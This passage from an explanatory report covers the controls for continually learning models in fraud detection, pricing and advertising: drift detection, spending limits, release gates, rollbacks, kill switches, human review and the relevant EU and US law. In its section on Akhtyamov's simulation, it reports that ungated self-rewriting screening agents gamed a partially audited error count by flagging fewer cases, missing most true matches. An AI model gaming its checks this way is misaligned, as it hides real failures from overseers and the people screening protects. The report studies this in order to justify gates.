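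A company can detect changes in the live model's behavior by comparing it with a frozen reference model, an approved version whose weights stay fixed. The reference model scores the same cases as the live model, but the company doesn't act on the reference scores.

| Live model | Frozen model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Worse | Steady | The live model has learned something wrong |
| Worse | Worse | Customers have changed, or an input that both models use has broken |
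| Steady | Worse | Ordinary drift, which the live model has followed |

Comparing the live model with a frozen one can mislead. Both models may be trained or scored on the same corrupted labels, and the frozen model can then look worse because it has not learned the errors in them. The live model's decisions also determine which outcomes people observe. The frozen model becomes outdated too, although the Bing model kept most of its advantage after two months without updates, which suggests that a reference can stay useful for weeks. Replacing the frozen model once a month would give people time to decide properly on each replacement.

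### What a drift detector can see

Engineers can also run a statistical test on the stream of errors or outcomes. A well-known one is ADWIN, which Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed so that nobody has to guess in advance how fast the data will change. ADWIN keeps a window of recent values between 0 and 1 and tries splitting it into an older and a newer part. If the two averages differ by more than a threshold, it drops the older part and can raise an alarm. For parts of size n₀ and n₁, the basic threshold is

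ε = √( ln(4/δ′) / (2m) ), with m = 1/(1/n₀ + 1/n₁) and δ′ = δ/(n₀ + n₁).

Here δ limits the chance of a false alarm. With 5,000 payments in each part and δ at 0.05, m is 2,500 and the threshold is about 5.2 percentage points. If the fraud rate doubles from 0.2% to 0.4%, the older part holds about 10 frauds and the newer part about 20. The test misses this change because 0.2 percentage points is well below the threshold.

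The basic threshold has to work for any distribution, including one that varies far more than rare fraud does. A tighter version uses the variance σ² observed in the window:

ε = √( (2/m) σ² ln(2/δ′) ) + (2/(3m)) ln(2/δ′).

At an average fraud rate of 0.3%, σ² is about 0.003, and the threshold falls to 0.9 percentage points. This makes the tighter test almost six times as sensitive as the basic one, but it would still miss the doubling. Catching it would take about 65,000 payments on each side of the change with the tighter test, and about five million with the basic one.

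The card issuer in the Dal Pozzolo studies handled about 160,000 payments a day, so it would collect 65,000 within ten hours, but most of their labels would take days or weeks to arrive. The issuer could instead monitor the precision of its alerts, since investigators label those quickly. At 100 checks a day, the ten days before a change and the ten days after it would each give 1,000 labels, enough for the basic test to detect a fall of about 11 points, such as from 70% to 59%.

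When there are no labels, engineers watch for changes in the inputs or predictions instead. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works, describes this as a common proxy for accuracy. This method can miss a new fraud that looks like ordinary shopping, and it can raise a false alarm when shopping changes over a holiday. Meta found that monitoring data distributions missed too many faulty models and raised too many false alarms to work for its ads.

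Faults that lose money slowly can cost more in total than faults that lose it quickly. A loss of $1 million an hour adds up to $250,000 in 15 minutes, while a loss of $10,000 an hour adds up to about $3.4 million in two weeks. Meta sets stricter detection deadlines for fast losses and uses separate, less immediate monitoring to find slow ones. Even so, it reported in 2023 that most of the harm to advertisers in recent years had occurred before it could detect the slow faults.

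### Limits the learner cannot change

Because problems take time to detect, companies also limit what a model can do in the meantime. A guardrail is a fixed limit, such as a price ceiling or bid cap, that the learner cannot change. The Meta advertiser who usually spent up to $3,000 on a Sunday could have set a hard daily limit of $6,000. If it had worked, it would have kept the $60,000 loss to $6,000, though it would also have limited spending on an unusually good day. The limit should run in separate software, so that one fault cannot disable both the limit and the bidder.

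A guardrail can introduce errors into the data a model learns from. Suppose a pricing program proposes $60, a ceiling lowers the price to $40, and 20 customers buy. If the log records the proposed price, the program credits $60 with 20 sales and $1,200 in revenue, although nobody would have paid $60. The log has to record the price customers saw. Engineers should also count how often the limit applies, because if the program reaches its ceiling every day, the ceiling is setting the price.

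Companies can also limit the size of each update, as the clipping methods on YouTube's models do, but small updates add up. If each hourly update can raise a price by 1%, the price can rise 27% in a day, about as fast as the Amazon textbook's did. A second limit, on the total distance from an approved reference, prevents this.

*Intelligent Elastic Feature Fading* (Di, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to a model's inputs. When Meta's engineers remove a feature from an ad-ranking model, their system withdraws it from a growing share of requests, usually 1% to 2% more each day, while the model adapts through its regular training. The system can pause or reverse the change if errors rise too far. In a live test, removing 50 features at once reduced performance by 0.83%, compared with 0.37% for gradual removal. After the abrupt removal, the model needed 7 to 10 billion more training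 examples to recover.

These are Meta's own results, and Di and colleagues warn that some features interact so strongly that the model may still need full retraining. Removing a feature at 2% a day takes 50 days, so the company allows faster rates for urgent cases such as privacy.

### Exploration with a spending limit

A price ceiling limits single actions, but a learner can also lose money through many permitted experiments. Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016), in *Conservative Bandits*, study a company that wants to try new web pages but cannot afford to fall more than 10% below the revenue of its current one. They require that

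Σ r_s(a_s) ≥ (1 − α) Σ r_s(0) for every round t,

with both sums running from s = 1 to t. Action 0 is the default, a_s is the action the learner chose, and α is the share of revenue the company is willing to risk.

Suppose the default page earns $1,000 a day and α is 10%. Each day on the default adds $100 to a safety budget, because the company has to earn only $900. A new page that earned nothing would use up $900, so the learner needs nine days on the default before it can risk one day on an unknown page. A page that earned $950 would add $50 to the budget, so testing a page slightly worse than the default doesn't reduce the budget.

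The algorithm, Conservative UCB, works as follows.

1. It picks the action that ordinary UCB would try next.
2. It estimates the safety budget after that action, using pessimistic values for every action whose average reward is uncertain.
3. If the budget would stay at or above zero, it takes the action. Otherwise it uses the default.

With K alternatives, n rounds and a logarithmic factor L, the regret is of order

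√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where μ₀ is the default's average reward on a scale from 0 to 1. The second term is the price of caution. Cutting α from 10% to 1% makes it ten times as large. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can avoid a cost of roughly this size in the worst case. If an adversary sets the rewards, their method's extra cost grows with 1/α², so the same cut makes it a hundred times as large. The simpler plan of using the default until the budget covers all later exploration does worse, because it multiplies the whole regret instead of adding to it.

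Later work refined the guarantee. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) studies a learner that uses information about each case. It shows that the reward lost to caution need not grow over time, and that the loss is smaller when the default is already close to the best choice. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the company actually receives, whereas Wu and colleagues mainly guarantee it for average rewards with high probability.

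The limit covers the running total, so it becomes weaker after a success. If a new page earns $1,200 a day for 1,000 days, the safety budget reaches $300,000, and the company could then earn nothing for 333 days without breaking the rule. A company would want a daily loss limit as well. The rule protects only the company's revenue, not customers who get a bad price in an experiment. In fraud detection, the learner would have to assume the worst about every payment that had not yet been labeled.

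### Checks before an update goes live

A release gate tests an update before it affects anyone. The first step is to check the data, because it is easier to keep bad labels out of a model than to remove what the model has learned from them. Meta uses automated systems that look for unusual changes in labels and keep its models from training on the affected data. But a successful flash sale can look like a tracking fault, and blocking the data also stops the model from adapting to the sale.

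Meta also tests every new snapshot of most of its ad-ranking models on data held back from training. The company reports that this system reduced snapshot corruption by 74% in two years without slowing updates. Meta measured its own system and does not define corruption, so the figure is hard to compare with other results. Testing on held-back data also can't reveal a fault that affects the labels in that data.

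In a shadow run, the new model scores live traffic while the old one makes the decisions. This exposes crashes, missing features and implausible predictions, but not how customers or competitors would respond to the new model's decisions. A fraud team also still lacks labels for the payments the old model blocked, unless it lets a random share of them through.

A staged rollout lets the new model make real decisions for a small part of the traffic. Meta (2023) describes serving several snapshots of a model at once to compare them. How long this takes depends on volume. Suppose a platform shows a million ads a day, 2% get clicks, and the new model handles 1% of displays. It would get about 200 clicks a day, but chance alone would vary that from roughly 172 to 228 on 95% of days, so a 10% drop could easily go unnoticed. Detecting a 1% change takes about 40,000 clicks, or 200 days of this traffic.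 Google's search ads, at 100,000 requests a second, would produce that many in about half an hour at the same click rate and traffic share, if each request showed one ad. Staging hourly updates is therefore feasible for a large ad platform but not for a smaller company or a fraud team waiting for disputes.

### When only one kind of mistake is visible

A gate has to measure the right errors, which is hard when some are much easier to see than others. *The Harness as the Only Mutable Surface* (Akhtyamov, 2026) simulates software agents that screen a lender's clients and rewrite their own screening rules. Each case is a possible match between a client and a list, such as one of politically exposed people, and the agent flags or clears it. Analysts review every flag but only 5% of the cleared cases.

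Partway through each run, the regulator's interpretation changed, which made the old rules raise too many false alarms. The agents proposed changes to fix this. In the ungated version, a change took effect if it reduced the number of visible errors. The gated version tested each change on past cases, relabelled under the new interpretation. It accepted the change only if the targeted errors fell by a statistically significant amount and the agent now got wrong no more than 0.5% of the cases it had previously got right.

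| Result over 90 runs | Gated | Ungated |
|---|---|---|
| Changes proposed | 7,449 | 5,353 |
| Changes accepted | 144 | 550 |
| Harmful changes accepted | 0 | 309 |
| Runs that ended with over 10% of true flags missed | 0 | 49 |

The ungated agents reduced false alarms by flagging less. When 5% of cleared cases are audited, 20 new misses show up as one error on average, so a change that removes two false alarms and adds 20 misses looks like an improvement. In one group of runs, the ungated agents ended up missing an average of 80% of the cases they should have flagged, and made more errors while adapting than agents that never changed. But they missed few cases when the new interpretation only moved a threshold, because the changes that removed visible errors were also correct.

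The gate also rejected correct changes. When Akhtyamov left the old labels on the past cases, it rejected all 8,490 proposals, including the exactly correct one 470 times. In the hardest setting, the 0.5% tolerance blocked the correct change in half of the runs, and raising it to 1% solved the problem. A gate that relies on last month's fraud cases could also reject a correct update after a new tactic appears, because those cases include no examples of the tactic.

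The study used synthetic data and simple programs instead of language models, and its model weights never changed. Akhtyamov considers the finding of no harmful changes weak evidence, because the cases used to audit the gate came from the same history as those used to run it. The comparison with the ungated agents is more informative. Counting each audited miss 20 times would be a simpler remedy, but the study did not test it.

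### Why going back is hard

If a bad update gets through, the company can try a rollback, returning the live system to an earlier model, configuration or state. For ordinary software this often works immediately, as it did when Cloudflare restored an earlier file. But when a company restores an earlier version of an online learning model, that version has to operate in conditions the faulty one has already changed.

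If the bad data is still in the training stream, a model restored to an earlier checkpoint will learn the same fault again when it retrains on that data. Engineers have to stop the learning and remove the bad events before they restart it.

The company also has to restore more than the weights. In FTRL-Proximal, each weight's learning rate falls as the sum of its squared gradients grows. With the settings in the earlier example, a weight whose sum is 100 has a learning rate of 0.045. If a burst of false labels raises the sum to 900, the rate drops to 0.016. If an engineer restored the weight but not the sum, the weight would learn about a third as fast as before. An auto-bidder has a similar problem if its value estimates return to normal while its pacing controller is still reacting to earlier overspending.

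If a slow fault began three weeks ago, engineers have to roll back to a model that is three weeks old. At the rate of decline that Ploshkin and colleagues measured, that model would have lost its whole advantage over the system it replaced. It may also depend on features that engineers have since removed. Rolling back also doesn't recover the budget an advertiser has spent or bring back a customer whose legitimate payment the system refused.

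### Kill switches and what replaces the model

A kill switch lets someone stop an automated system quickly. A learning system needs at least two, one to stop the learning and one to stop the model, because the model may already be faulty when the learning stops. Stopping the model leaves its job undone unless there is a fallback, and the right fallback depends on the job.

| System | If the model simply stops | Possible fallback | Cost of the fallback |
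|---|---|---|---|
| Click prediction | The auction cannot compare bids per click | Last good weights, then each ad's average click rate | Poorer ranking, especially for new ads |
| Auto-bidding | The advertiser's ads disappear | Fixed bids under a hard spending limit | Missed sales and some overpriced clicks |
| Fraud screening | All payments pass, or none do | Handwritten rules and manual review of large payments | More fraud and slower payments |
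| Dynamic pricing | The seller has no current price | The last price list a person approved | Lost revenue when demand changes |

Someone has to decide when to use the switch, and that can take a long time, as it did with the Sydney fares. An automatic trigger is faster but will sometimes stop a healthy system. The switch also has to work when the main system does not, unlike the Cloudflare dashboard, which most customers couldn't log in to during the outage. Running the fallback on a small share of ordinary traffic would show that it still works and give engineers another baseline for the live model.

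### What a human reviewer can judge

A model that updates hourly produces 8,760 checkpoints a year. Spending 30 minutes on each would require more than two full-time reviewers for one model and about 240 for 100 models. Meta has hundreds of ad models in production.

Hiring those reviewers would not solve the problem, because a person can learn almost nothing from a list of changed weights. A single weight in a neural network has no meaning apart from the others, and one update may change millions of them. Akhtyamov argues that engineers cannot break such an update down into named changes, each with a cause and a test, as they can with an edit to a written rule. Checking individual predictions is of limited help, because a large change in one may only be the ordinary variation that Anil and colleagues found between copies of the same model.

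A reviewer can judge a sample of the decisions that an update would reverse. If 1% of the reversed decisions are serious mistakes, a random sample of 200 has a 13% chance of containing none of them. Sampling more heavily from large payments or large price changes would make the review more useful but miss small errors that affect many people.

Reviewers may also defer to the model, as JD.com's experts may have done when SHERLOCK's written verdicts shortened their reviews. A company can test for this by occasionally inserting cases with verdicts it knows are wrong and counting how many the reviewers catch. It can also ask some reviewers for their own judgement before showing them the model's score.

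People can supervise decisions more effectively when those decisions are rare and readable. They can choose the objective, approve the data sources, set the guardrails and decide which errors the gate counts. In Akhtyamov's design, a person writes the new rule that relabels the past cases, and the software searches for a way to follow it. A mistake in that rule would spread to every later change, but the rule is short enough for another person to check. Better diagnostic tools also save human effort when something goes wrong. Meta reports that its tools halved the time needed to find the cause of a prediction problem.

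### Would slower updates be safer?

Scheduled updates leave more time for human review and automated checks, but they make the model staler. For the largest ad companies, even a small loss of accuracy is expensive. Meta earned over $113 billion from advertising in 2022, so a 0.1% fall in revenue would have cost it about $113 million. But Meta also estimates that checking models before release prevented a similar amount of harm to advertisers, in the hundreds of millions of dollars.

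A company can compromise between continuous learning and a weekly release by training the model continuously but serving a version that is a few hours old, which gives the checks time to finish. In ByteDance's simulation, updating every five hours instead of every 30 minutes reduced AUC by only 0.14 points. That would be a small loss for several hours of extra time to catch problems, although the live test suggested that fresh models can matter much more.

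The case for scheduled updates is stronger in fraud detection. Labels arrive late, and in the study by Amekoe and colleagues, monthly retraining on three months of data beat an online method that learned from every label. Waiting a few more days for a review would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. A new fraud tactic can still do a lot of damage during that wait, so investigators need a faster way to respond, such as a handwritten rule that a colleague can read and approve the same day.

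In pricing, people can often review the output directly. A hotel manager who can't inspect a demand model's weights can still read tomorrow's prices for 20 room types before guests see them. This check is impractical for a ride-hailing service that changes fares every few minutes, so the service has to rely on a fare ceiling that someone approved in advance.

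## What does the law require?

Companies can choose whether to use most of the controls in the previous section, but the law requires some of them for some systems. The relevant rules cover updates to a system, decisions about people, the data used to set prices, and coordination between firms. Almost none of these rules apply to a pricing program that uses no personal data and no confidential data from competitors, whatever it learns.

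### Updates under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act directly addresses models that change after release. Its strictest requirements apply to "high-risk" systems, including those for hiring and credit assessment. If a high-risk system continues to learn, Article 15(4) requires its provider to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any such feedback loops. The provider is the company that develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into use or on the market under its own name. Article 10 also requires the provider to examine training data for harmful bias, especially where outputs influence future inputs, according to the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

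Suppose a lender's own model starts to refuse everyone from one district, and so never gets the repayment data that could correct it. To comply, the lender might approve a small random share of these applicants, much as a payment company can release some suspicious payments. The Act does not prescribe a method. It addresses biased outputs, so it probably would not cover a loop that only costs the company revenue.

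Before a high-risk system goes into use, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment to check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43(4) requires a new assessment after any "substantial modification" (SpringLex, 2024). Changes from continued learning are exempt if the provider determined them beforehand and they formed part of the original assessment (*Recital 128*), so hourly updates that meet these conditions do not each require a new assessment. The provider must also describe the planned changes in the instructions for use.

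Nobody can list a model's future weights, so the exemption is useful only if a provider can describe the limits of the changes instead. A lender could state the data sources, the minimum accuracy for each group of applicants and how far the model may move from an approved reference. An update within those limits would be a planned change, and one outside them would need a new assessment. This reading is plausible, but the Act does not specify how precise the description must be.

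A bank that substantially modifies a high-risk system it bought may become the system's new provider and take on a provider's duties. This could happen, for example, if the bank retrains a purchased credit model on its own customers' data. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report from a Brussels think tank, calls for clearer rules on when a company becomes the new provider and what the original provider still has to do.

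High-risk systems must also keep logs, and people must be able to override their outputs or halt the systems in a safe state. The law does not separately mention stopping the learning, but a system that learns needs a switch for that too.

### Which systems count as high-risk

Annex III of the Act lists most of the high-risk uses. Its credit category covers systems that assess people's creditworthiness, but expressly excludes those that detect financial fraud. A lender's model may therefore have to meet the feedback-loop duty, while a payment filter does not, even if it refuses many more people. If a bank used one score both to stop fraud and to set credit limits, the exclusion would probably not cover its use for credit limits.

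| System | High-risk under Annex III? |
|---|---|
| Credit scoring of individuals | Yes |
| Payment-fraud detection | No |
| Hotel, grocery or ride pricing | No |
| Pricing of life or health insurance for individuals | Yes |
| Click prediction and bidding for ordinary ads | No |
| Placing targeted job ads | Yes, if the system is intended for recruitment |

The job-ad entry could apply to the kind of skewed ad delivery that Ali and colleagues found on Facebook. It is less clear whether the entry covers a general ad system that carries some job ads. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of this part of the Act, states that a system listed in Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. This rule does not apply to systems outside the list, so profiling users does not by itself make an ad system high-risk.

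The largest platforms and search engines have other duties under the EU's Digital Services Act, including risk assessments and audits. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the AI Act, treats these as the starting point for assessing AI systems built into such services.

The amendment also postponed the high-risk requirements. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review, and moved the compliance date for systems listed in Annex III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028. As of December 2026, no provider has to meet the feedback-loop duty yet.

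Some systems may not have to comply with the new rules even in 2028. A system on the market before the deadline can continue without complying unless its design changes significantly. The recital on this grace period does not specify whether continual changes to the weights count as a change of design. If they do not, a credit model released in November 2027 could keep learning for years without having to comply.

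### Guidance for US banks

US guidance on how banks manage models is not binding. On 17 April 2026, three federal regulators replaced the guidance that banks had followed since 2011. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) states that it sets no enforceable standards and that examiners will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. Regulators can still act if poor model management leads to a violation of law or unsafe banking practices.

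The guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. It covers statistical models and AI models that are neither generative nor agentic. *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, an opinion piece in American Banker, lists fraud detection among the uses. The guidance excludes simple rule-based software with no statistical theory behind it. In a card system like the one Dal Pozzolo and colleagues describe, the statistical model would fall under the guidance, but many of the handwritten rules that block payments might not.

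The guidance offers only general principles for models that change in use. Banks usually validate a model before its first use, then revalidate it at intervals that depend partly on how often and how much it changes. They should also compare its outputs with real outcomes, and consider adjusting or rebuilding it if performance falls well short of expectations. The guidance does not specify whether an automatic weight update counts as a model change, or when a series of small updates should prompt a new validation. A bank could validate the learning procedure once and rely on monitoring afterwards, but late fraud labels would limit what it could learn from that monitoring.

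More specific advice may follow. The OCC, which regulates US national banks, said in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the agencies planned to ask for public comments on banks' use of AI.

### When a decision affects a person

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, applies whether or not a system learns. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, if EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or if the person has explicitly agreed to it.

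If a fraud model blocks a €180 headphone purchase and nobody reviews the block, the decision is solely automated. Its effect is probably not significant enough for Article 22 to apply if the customer can pay another way. An automatic block is much more likely to qualify if it leaves someone abroad without a working card or freezes the account that receives their wages.

The company that calculates the score may be responsible even if another company refuses the payment. In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case involving SCHUFA, a German credit-scoring company. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, which argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. Otherwise,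 people could lose their protection, because the lender might not know how the score worked and the scoring company would not have to explain it.

The same reasoning could apply to a company that sells fraud scores to banks or shops, if they nearly always follow the scores and the consequences are serious. One supplier's score could also lead many shops to refuse the same person, making the effect more significant. But the judgment was about credit, so extending it to payment blocks is an inference.

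Article 22 of the GDPR may allow automatic blocking. A recital mentions fraud monitoring as something the law may authorise. When a company relies on a contract or consent instead, it must let the person ask for human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. These reviews would also give the company some of its missing labels, since a reviewer may find that a blocked payment was legitimate. But people who complain are not a random sample of everyone the model blocks, so their cases cannot replace a randomised test.

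Decisions are harder to explain afterwards if the model that made them keeps changing. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held in a case involving the credit-information company Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used in an automated decision about them. A model that updates hourly changes 504 times in three weeks. Companies therefore have a practical reason to keep old checkpoints, since explaining a refusal from three weeks ago may require the version that made it and the inputs it used.

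### Personal data behind a price

Several US states and two cities now restrict surveillance pricing, the use of personal data to set a customer's price. The National Law Review describes the laws in Maryland, Connecticut and New York. *New Jersey Bans Surveillance Pricing and Freezes Digital Shelf Labels* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports New Jersey's law, and *NYC to bar surveillance pricing as momentum for bans grows nationwide* (Smalley, 2026) covers the two cities' restrictions.

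| Place | Status | Main rule |
|---|---|---|
| New York State | In force since 10 November 2025 | Sellers must disclose that an algorithm used the customer's personal data to set the price |
| Maryland | In force since 1 October 2026 | Large food retailers and food delivery services may not use personal data to charge an individual more for tax-exempt food |
| New Jersey | Governor's signature announced 23 July 2026 | Businesses may not use personal data to charge shoppers different prices for identical products |
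| Connecticut | Starts 1 July 2027 | Bans surveillance pricing by retailers and delivery services, and requires many other online sellers to disclose it |
| Seattle | Signed in October 2026 | Bans surveillance pricing |
| New York City | Council passed it on 12 November 2026, awaiting the mayor's signature on 16 November | Would ban surveillance pricing from one year after it becomes law |
| New York State, One Fair Price Act | Legislature passed it in June 2026, still unsigned in mid-November | Would replace the disclosure rule with a ban |

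The scope of New Jersey's law is less certain than the table suggests. PYMNTS describes a rule for businesses in general, while *New York City Becomes the Latest City to Ban Surveillance Pricing*, by the privacy advocacy group EPIC, links to EPIC's own report of a grocery ban that lets people sue. The law also pauses new electronic shelf labels for a year, although stores can keep the ones they have. The pause is the only measure in the table that restricts a pricing technology whether or not it uses personal data, but it applies to how stores display prices and doesn't limit how they learn what to charge.

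None of these measures appears to cover a learner that varies prices without using personal data. A hotel can raise its price for everyone as rooms fill up, and a seller can try $33 one week and $35 the next. Maryland's law defines "dynamic pricing" as setting a personalised price, so it doesn't cover what most companies mean by the term. The laws don't address a pricing program that has settled on the wrong price, as long as it quotes everyone the same price.

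Whether these laws cover the Instacart price tests may depend on what counts as personal data. If the company assigned shoppers to prices at random and without personal data, as it said, the tests would probably be outside most of these laws. But software needs some identifier, such as an account number, to keep showing a shopper the same price. A regulator could argue that this identifier is personal data, but the company would reply that the number is used only to record a random draw and doesn't indicate what the shopper would pay.

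Definitions also differ in how they treat prices set for groups. A program might learn from shopping histories that some customers rarely compare prices, and charge all of them 50 cents more. Connecticut's definition covers prices for a "group of consumers". Before passing its law, Maryland's legislature removed those words from one of the law's two restrictions, which may make group prices easier to defend there.

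A learner can also start personalising prices without anyone deciding that it should. If its inputs include purchase history, an update may give that history more weight, and regular customers may be charged more. The simplest way to comply is to leave personal data out of the inputs. A person can check that this has been done without understanding the model's weights.

Discounts are harder to control, because a shop could raise its standard price to $6 and offer $1 off to everyone except the customers its model expects to pay in full. To prevent this, New York City's bill would allow customised discounts only under disclosed conditions that apply uniformly, according to the law firm Fox Rothschild's summary, *NYC Surveillance Pricing Ban* (2026). Customers could also ask which personal data affected a price and how. The city could impose penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, and each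 affected customer or transaction could count as a separate violation, so one bad update that reached 10,000 customers could in theory cost $10 million.

Legislators have acted on limited evidence. The New York City Council cited a whistleblower's claim that a ride-hailing company charged people more when their phone batteries were low, but Smalley notes that there is little public evidence of how widely companies use surveillance pricing.

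The EU relies mainly on disclosure. Its Consumer Rights Directive requires online sellers to tell customers when automated decision-making has personalised a price. A recital to the amending directive excludes prices that change quickly in response to market demand alone, so a learner that uses no personal data is outside this rule too.

### Coordination between firms

Competition law already covers companies that agree to fix prices and use software to do it. In 2015, for example, a seller of posters on Amazon pleaded guilty after agreeing on prices with his competitors and writing code to carry out the agreement. Newer rules mostly concern competitors that use the same pricing software.

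California's AB 325, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning one that two or more people use and that relies on competitor data to influence prices. According to the National Law Review's summary of state laws, the law bans using or distributing such an algorithm as part of a conspiracy to restrain trade, or while coercing someone to adopt its recommended price. The law does not define "coerces".

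This law would probably not cover the two Q-learning programs that Calvano and colleagues studied if each firm had built its own, because the firms would not share an algorithm. If both firms bought the same program and it used competitors' prices, it might count as a common algorithm. But someone suing them would still have to show a conspiracy or coercion, and high prices alone would not prove either.

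Connecticut has a stricter rule for housing. Since January 2026, it has banned the use of software that draws on competitors' nonpublic data to recommend rents or advise landlords to leave homes empty. The ban applies even without proof that landlords agreed to coordinate.

RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords, accepted limits on the data its models can learn from when it settled a case brought by the US Justice Department. According to the department's November 2025 announcement, RealPage's software may not use competitors' confidential data when it calculates a rent, and its engineers may train models on such data only once it is at least a year old. Gardner and Londoño (2026), in *Are Algorithms Enabling Automated Collusion?*, add that the data must be geographically broad. The settlement therefore prevents RealPage from learning online from competitors' confidential leases. It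 binds only the parties to the case, so it is at most a guide for other software companies.

Courts have reached different results on hotel software called Rainmaker. A federal appeals court ruled for Las Vegas hotels in 2025, but the plaintiffs had already dropped their claim that the hotels conspired through the software. Another appeals court later revived a case about Atlantic City hotels, in which nonpublic data was a central issue.

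### Should independent learning be unlawful?

None of these disputes involved separate programs that learned on their own to keep prices high. The main US and EU bans on price-fixing apply only when firms agree or otherwise coordinate. A firm that only watches and responds to a competitor's public price usually does not break them, even if both firms end up charging more.

Gardner and Londoño, writing for the libertarian Cato Institute, oppose new legislation. They argue that pricing programs learned to charge high prices only under particular experimental conditions, such as few competitors and no new entrants. They add that pricing software can help small firms enter a market, and that lowering barriers to entry is a better remedy than investigating software. They point to RealPage as evidence that existing law can deal with real abuses.

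The RealPage case supports their view on shared confidential data but has little bearing on independent learning, where there may be no shared data to restrict. In the tests by Calvano and colleagues, new competitors reduced high prices but did not eliminate them.

The argument for extending the law predates pricing algorithms. Richard Posner, a US judge and legal scholar, argued that when a few large sellers keep prices high by matching each other, they have in effect made an agreement. One seller makes an offer by raising its price, and the others accept by raising theirs. Customers lose as much as they would under an explicit deal. Donald Turner, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, argued that courts would have no workable remedy, because a judge cannot order a firm to ignore its competitors' prices and is poorly equipped to decide what a reasonable price would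 be.

Turner's objection is somewhat weaker for software, because a court could ban a particular design, such as one that punishes price cuts. Experts could also freeze a program and test how it responds to a competitor, which they cannot do with a sales manager. But a ban on certain designs would miss programs that reach high prices without threats. Banning high prices instead would also make sellers liable when they merely failed to learn, like the two who ignored each other and settled on $25 even though each could have earned more by cutting its price. Giving regulators the power to obtain and test pricing programs would help them tell these cases apart, whether or not legislators later ban any of them.

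### What trading firms have to do

EU rules for algorithmic trading, set out in Article 17 of the financial markets directive MiFID II and in Delegated Regulation 2017/589, are much more specific. They apply to investment firms whose software makes trading decisions, whether or not it learns.

| Duty on trading firms | Nearest EU counterpart for fraud detection, pricing and ad bidding |
|---|---|
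| Test an algorithm before use and before each substantial update | General IT rules for banks and payment companies, and testing of high-risk AI from December 2027 |
| Have a designated person authorise each substantial update | Approval of IT changes at banks and payment companies |
| Limit the price, value and volume of orders | No general counterpart |
| Be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once (a kill function) | A way to halt high-risk AI, from December 2027 |
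| Monitor in real time, with alerts within five seconds | No comparable deadline |

The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires financial companies to test, approve and record changes to their IT systems. This includes updates to the software around a fraud model, but it is less clear whether each new set of learned weights counts as a change.

Most of these duties have no equivalent in ordinary pricing or ad bidding. No general EU rule requires an online shop to set a price ceiling or an auto-bidder to have a kill function. Trading venues must also be able to pause trading when prices move sharply, but ad exchanges have no similar duty for sharp moves in bids.

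Part of this difference is reasonable, because a faulty trading program can disrupt a market that many other firms depend on, while a shop that misprices its goods mainly harms itself and its customers. This reasoning applies less well to ad auctions, where one company's software may bid for many advertisers at once and each bid can change what others pay. A rule that software must stop bidding when it cannot apply a cap would have addressed the 2023 failure of Meta's cost caps without requiring anyone to review a model.

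The trading rules would be harder to apply to online learning. They require approval of a "substantial update", which suits software that engineers change in distinct releases. If a model changes a little every hour, someone would have to decide how much accumulated change requires a new test and approval.
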